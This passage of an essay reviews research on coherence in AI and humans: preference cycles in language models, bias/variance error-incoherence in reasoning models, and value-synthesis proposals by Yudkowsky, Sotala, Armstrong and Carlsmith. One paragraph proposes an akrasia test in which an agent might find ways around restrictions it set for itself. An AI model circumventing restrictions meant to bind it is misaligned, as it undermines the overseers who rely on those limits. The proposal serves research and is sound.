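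Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one, chosen at random, for each answer. Combining these answers can produce cycles, just as majority voting can. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and trace it to training on text and feedback from people with incompatible values. In most cases, their account predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

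The table shows the effective number of rankings. It equals 1 if a single ranking produces every answer and 2 if two rankings are equally common. An asterisk marks estimates that the fitting procedure could not determine precisely.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
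| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.6. The data combine many people, who may disagree with one another, so this figure doesn't show that each person has two or three rankings.

The results for cities and half-lives are the best reason not to treat these rankings as parts with values. Ranking cities by population is a factual task, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular items. Such confusion could also produce several rankings of moral dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish multiple rankings from errors that occur together,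 and they make no claim about the mechanisms inside the models.

A model's preferences can also be inconsistent without forming a cycle. For example, it might value one hotel room at $30 more than a second, and the second at $20 more than a third, but the first at only $40 more than the third. The ranking is consistent, but the last difference should be $50. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests for this stricter kind of consistency in models that estimate a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotel rooms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of consistency tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

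### Whether AI systems fail in the same way each time

Sohl-Dickstein later tested his idea on AI systems with several colleagues. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Here it is for three people who all want to get up at 6, with errors in squared hours:

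| Gets up at | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 every day | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 6 or 8, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 or 8, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

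Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. A model can improve and still become more incoherent by this measure. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, the total error drops from 8 to 3, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are better evidence that failures vary between attempts than that goals do. A programming agent could fail different tests on each attempt even if it was always trying to pass them all. The researchers also used tasks with clear targets, and they warn that bias, meaning consistent error, could dominate if developers train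 a system toward a badly specified goal.

Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several answers to the same question. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Averaging works for quiz questions but not for most actions in the world, such as sending an email, because an agent can't take the action several times and average the results.

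Error-incoherence doesn't measure inner conflict either. If Maud snoozes until 8 every day, her error is entirely bias, so she counts as perfectly coherent. More capable models can have fewer cycles in their preferences and more scattered errors on hard questions because the two measures concern different things.

The paper also includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published earlier. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that the first group ranked as more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. But people may notice more contradictions in the lives of famous humans than in the lives of animals they know little about.

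### What the human case still adds

These measurements are better evidence about language models than an analogy with people. They show that preferences over simple outcomes tend to become more consistent as models become more capable. The human case shows only that intelligence and inner conflict can coexist, which is no basis for predicting a trend in either direction.

Human inner conflict is useful for interpreting tests of AI coherence. Some people who choose consistently in a laboratory presumably still sleep through their alarms, so a low rate of preference cycles doesn't show that a mind will stick to a plan for weeks. Most of the studies tested models on isolated choices, and even the programming tasks didn't require an agent to make a plan one day and keep to it the next.

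Researchers could test AI agents for something closer to akrasia. They could ask an agent to plan a long project, record which steps it considers most important, and let it set reminders or restrictions for itself. Later they could offer it easier work while keeping the reasons for the plan in view. If the agent kept skipping the steps it had endorsed, it would resemble Maud. If researchers blocked the easier work and the agent found new ways around its own restrictions, that would be better evidence of a competing goal. An agent that dropped the plan only when the reasons were no longer in view would more likely have a memory problem.

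## Integrating conflicting drives as a model for reflecting on values

When Maud snoozes, her better judgment is fairly clear, because she regrets snoozing every day. Other conflicts are harder to judge. Suppose she gets a job offer abroad. One drive pulls her toward ambitious work, and another toward her parents nearby. She may have all the facts and still be torn. Dai raised a version of this problem in 2009, when he wondered whose preferences one would extract from an agent made of a master and a slave. When Maud's drives conflict, it isn't obvious what acting on her "real" values would mean.

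### What a person would want on reflection

One answer is that her real values are those she would reach by thinking well enough for long enough. Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A but his "volition" is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

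Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. "Coherence" here means agreement among many people's wishes, rather than consistency in one person's choices. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

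The procedure also has to deal with conflict inside each person. In a second example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. In terms of parts, the procedure overrules the part of Fred that hates Steve because the rest of him wants to be rid of that hatred.

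Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the person's eventual wishes are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three weaken the case for doing something more than the case for preventing something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, this may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should visibly stop rather than guess.

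The plan therefore requires enough convergence to act on, but not complete agreement. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says the task is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and use whatever has the most coherent support. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's judgments, principles and wishes about their own wishes no longer conflict.

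This would help Maud if her conflict comes from a mistaken belief, such as that her parents need her when they would manage well without her. If she would still be torn after learning everything relevant, the answer depends on the person she wishes she were, and she may wish to be both an ambitious engineer and a devoted daughter.

### Principles that every part can accept

When a reader of his akrasia essay asked what the model implied for AI alignment, Sotala described personal ethics as an attempt to find principles that all of a person's subagents can broadly accept as serving their interests. He described a society's ethics as the same kind of attempt, made among its members. On this view, murder is wrong because the overwhelming majority of people would rather live where nobody gets murdered.

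Sotala compares this with the moral parliament, a way of making decisions when one is unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, and the delegates negotiate. He doubts that subagents care about ethical theories. In his model they care about sensations and the emotional tone of experiences. Power also shifts differently, with some subagents gaining influence when a person is afraid or sexually aroused. Principles agreed in advance can stop a briefly powerful subagent from doing something the others would reverse as soon as the balance changed.

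Maud might adopt the rule that she won't accept or refuse a job for a week after a quarrel with her parents. Both drives could accept it, since either might be the weaker one when she decides. The rule doesn't settle whether she should go abroad, and Sotala wouldn't expect a general principle to do that. He sees ethics as a continuing negotiation over particular problems, and compares ranking whole worlds in the abstract to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw.

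Agreement among Maud's parts can't make a principle fair to other people, so Sotala also needs the social level. "Accept" is also hard to take literally if parts are only clusters of beliefs and emotions, as he later described them. A more modest version would count a principle as acceptable to all of Maud's parts if she thought of it while calm and still endorses it when she is homesick, frightened or excited about work.

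### Armstrong's synthesis

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted a result that an AI could compute. His research agenda of June 2019 proposes combining one person's preferences into a single utility function. Behavior alone can't reveal those preferences, because the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and errors, so he starts with how people imagine situations:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each compares a few imagined situations, usually two, that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels.
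2. Ask short hypothetical questions to bring out preferences that the person isn't currently thinking about. Long or leading questions could create preferences that weren't there before. Answers about extreme situations count for less.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
4. Put the preferences on a common scale.
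5. Use the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", to raise or lower the weights. A vague wish of this kind need not override a strong ordinary preference, such as love for a particular person.
6. Add everything up, allowing for the person's views about how to do so, and check the result for disasters.

Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The procedure corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs, but a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted. He also acknowledges that the procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one.

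In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says he wants a utility function because it should be stable. As people become better able to change their own minds, he expects the pressure to avoid pointless losses to push them toward one anyway. Petersen's proof weakens this argument, since an agent that plans ahead can avoid such losses without ranking every option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. If Maud's career and her parents are incommensurable, the procedure fails at step 4.

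### How the combining rule changes the answer

Even with a common scale, simple addition can go wrong. Armstrong explains in *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* that his own first method had this problem. To restate his example with drinks, suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, coffee to water, tea to water, tea to juice and tea to milk, all equally strongly. If the preferred drink in each comparison gains half a point and the other loses half a point, coffee and tea both score 1, although the person prefers coffee to tea. Tea ties only because it appears in more comparisons. If we add that the person prefers tea to cola, tea scores higher than coffee.

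His replacement method sets the scores to minimize the squared differences between their gaps and the stated preferences. Coffee then scores ⅔ of a point more than tea, water ⅔ less, and juice and milk a full point less. Changing only the arithmetic corrected the order.

The rule matters even more when two drives want different things. Suppose Maud's drives score her options like this:

| Option | Ambition | Family | Sum | Product |
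|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Job near her parents | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Middling job two hours away | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Adding the two sides' scores ranks either extreme above the compromise, 10 to 8, while multiplying them ranks the compromise higher, 16 to 9. Nash bargaining, a theory of fair agreements, picks the option with the largest product of each side's gain over its fallback, which is what that side gets if there is no agreement. Here the fallback is zero for both sides. A sum ignores how evenly the gains are split, which is also why Ngo doubts weighted sums in his work on coalitional agency.

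Neither rule is neutral. The sum depends on the units, so if we double all the family scores, the job near her parents wins with 1 + 18 = 19. The same change doubles every product, so the order stays the same. The product is therefore useful when we can't compare the strength of two drives, but it can also give a passing whim as much weight as a lifelong attachment.

The product depends on the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement Maud would drift into working long hours where she is, which is worth 3.5 to ambition and 0 to family. The job abroad now scores (9 − 3.5) × 1 = 5.5, and the middling job only (4 − 3.5) × 4 = 2. The job near her parents is ruled out because it gives ambition less than the 3.5 it would get without a deal. A drive that already controls her habits therefore gets more of what it wants.

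If the fallback is zero, the product also lets any drive veto an option. If leaving Steve alone is worth nothing to Fred's hatred, that option scores zero no matter how good it is for his other drives. Someone has to make a value judgment beforehand about which drives belong in the negotiation.

Lotteries are a further complication, because if Maud tossed a coin between the two extremes, each drive could expect 5 points, and the product would be 25, higher than the compromise's. For choices that come up often, such as where to spend a holiday, she could alternate between the two. If she chose a career by coin toss, the losing drive would have to live with the result for years and would have good reason to reopen the question.

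Armstrong thought preferences about what kind of person to be were more fragile than preferences about the world, and he considered another rule for them. This rule is close to judging each option by its lowest score, and it would also favor the middling job, by 4 to 1.

*Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses a related problem in combining different people's preferences. Many people have preferences about how others behave, such as wanting them to adopt a religion. Drives can have the same kind of preference about one another. If ambition "wants" Maud to stop missing her parents, including that wish counts ambition twice.

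### Whether reflection has a single answer

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He finds the view attractive but argues that a person may have many idealized versions who disagree with each other.

The order of reflection is one reason. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it should be part of working out their values. Beforehand, the change looks more like brainwashing, though they would call it an insight afterwards. Similarly, a year abroad might leave Maud certain that she should go, while a year of caring for her father might leave her certain that she should stay. Even if she eventually has both experiences,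 the first may shape what she learns from the second.

It also matters which part moderates. Carlsmith considers someone who wants a coworker to suffer and also wants not to have this desire. Idealization usually favors the second desire, as Yudkowsky does in the case of Fred and Steve. Carlsmith asks what gives the second desire its authority, since both are desires. If we appeal to the person's own views about how to reflect, they may be torn about that too. If we appeal to the views they would have after reflecting, we need to know which kind of reflection to use. Their approval of the process afterwards isn't enough to justify it, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

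A reader of the essay added that the first steps of idealization can change the balance of power within a conflicted person, as they can within a group. Salamon's worry that articulate parts overpower less verbal ones also applies to Armstrong's procedure, because the procedure relies partly on answers to questions.

Yudkowsky expected some of this, and wanted the AI to leave options open where the outcome depends on decisions people have not yet made. Armstrong hopes that the arbitrary choices in his procedure won't matter much, because strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, would keep every version from disaster. Carlsmith agrees that idealized selves may have a lot in common; for example, none of his plausible ones would devote their resources to eating bricks. People who can't agree on a voting system can also still reject one under which everybody loses badly.

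The reader who raised the balance of power also proposed reflecting in small steps, with the person endorsing each step before taking the next. This prevents sudden jumps, but a long series of endorsed steps could still lead somewhere the original person would have rejected.

These replies are more convincing about what to avoid than about what to choose. They would rule out eating bricks, but reasonable versions of Maud could take either job. Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their idealized selves as advisers but must decide for themselves how much to listen. If he is right, there may be no fact about which job fits Maud's values better until she makes a choice that partly settles what those values are.

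### Telling integration from a quiet victory

Suppose Maud reflects for a month, takes the job abroad and feels at peace. She may have integrated her ambition with the other drive, or her ambition may have just suppressed it. Bob burned out a second time after his Internal Double Crux session, which suggests that we can't tell which happened from the fact that she feels at peace.

Her later decisions would be better evidence. If she has integrated the two drives, news that matters to her family should still affect what she does. She might book regular flights home without anyone having to complain, and reconsider the job if her father became ill. If one drive overrode the other, she would be more likely to leave her plans unchanged or avoid calls that might bring bad news. Researchers could ask people at the time of a decision what would change their minds, and if any of those things later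 happen, check whether they do.

Researchers could also randomly assign which side of a dilemma speaks first. If the side that spoke first usually won, the format would be determining the outcome. Asking people again when their mood favors the losing side would show whether the agreement holds outside the session.

A person can integrate conflicting drives without giving each one part of what it wants. Fred can learn from his hatred that Steve is dangerous and go to the police, while completely rejecting the hatred's plan.

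### Conflicts worth keeping

Armstrong warns against removing conflict for its own sake. He told the Future of Life Institute that a reflective equilibrium is easy to reach with very simple preferences, or with preferences that don't favor anything. He thinks the risk of losing valuable preferences far outweighs any gain in simplicity or elegance. Maud could end her conflict by ceasing to care about her parents, but as she is now, she would see that as a loss.

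Armstrong also notes in his research agenda that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. A mind that can still change its values has to pursue its present ones somewhat less efficiently, and he had no settled way to build this into his procedure.

Whether a conflict is worth keeping seems to depend on how much it harms the person and what it still helps them notice. Maud gains nothing from her struggle with the alarm, so almost any way of resolving it would be an improvement. She also has to choose between the jobs, but she can take one and still want what the other offered. If she goes abroad, missing her parents may prompt her to call home and find out that they need help.
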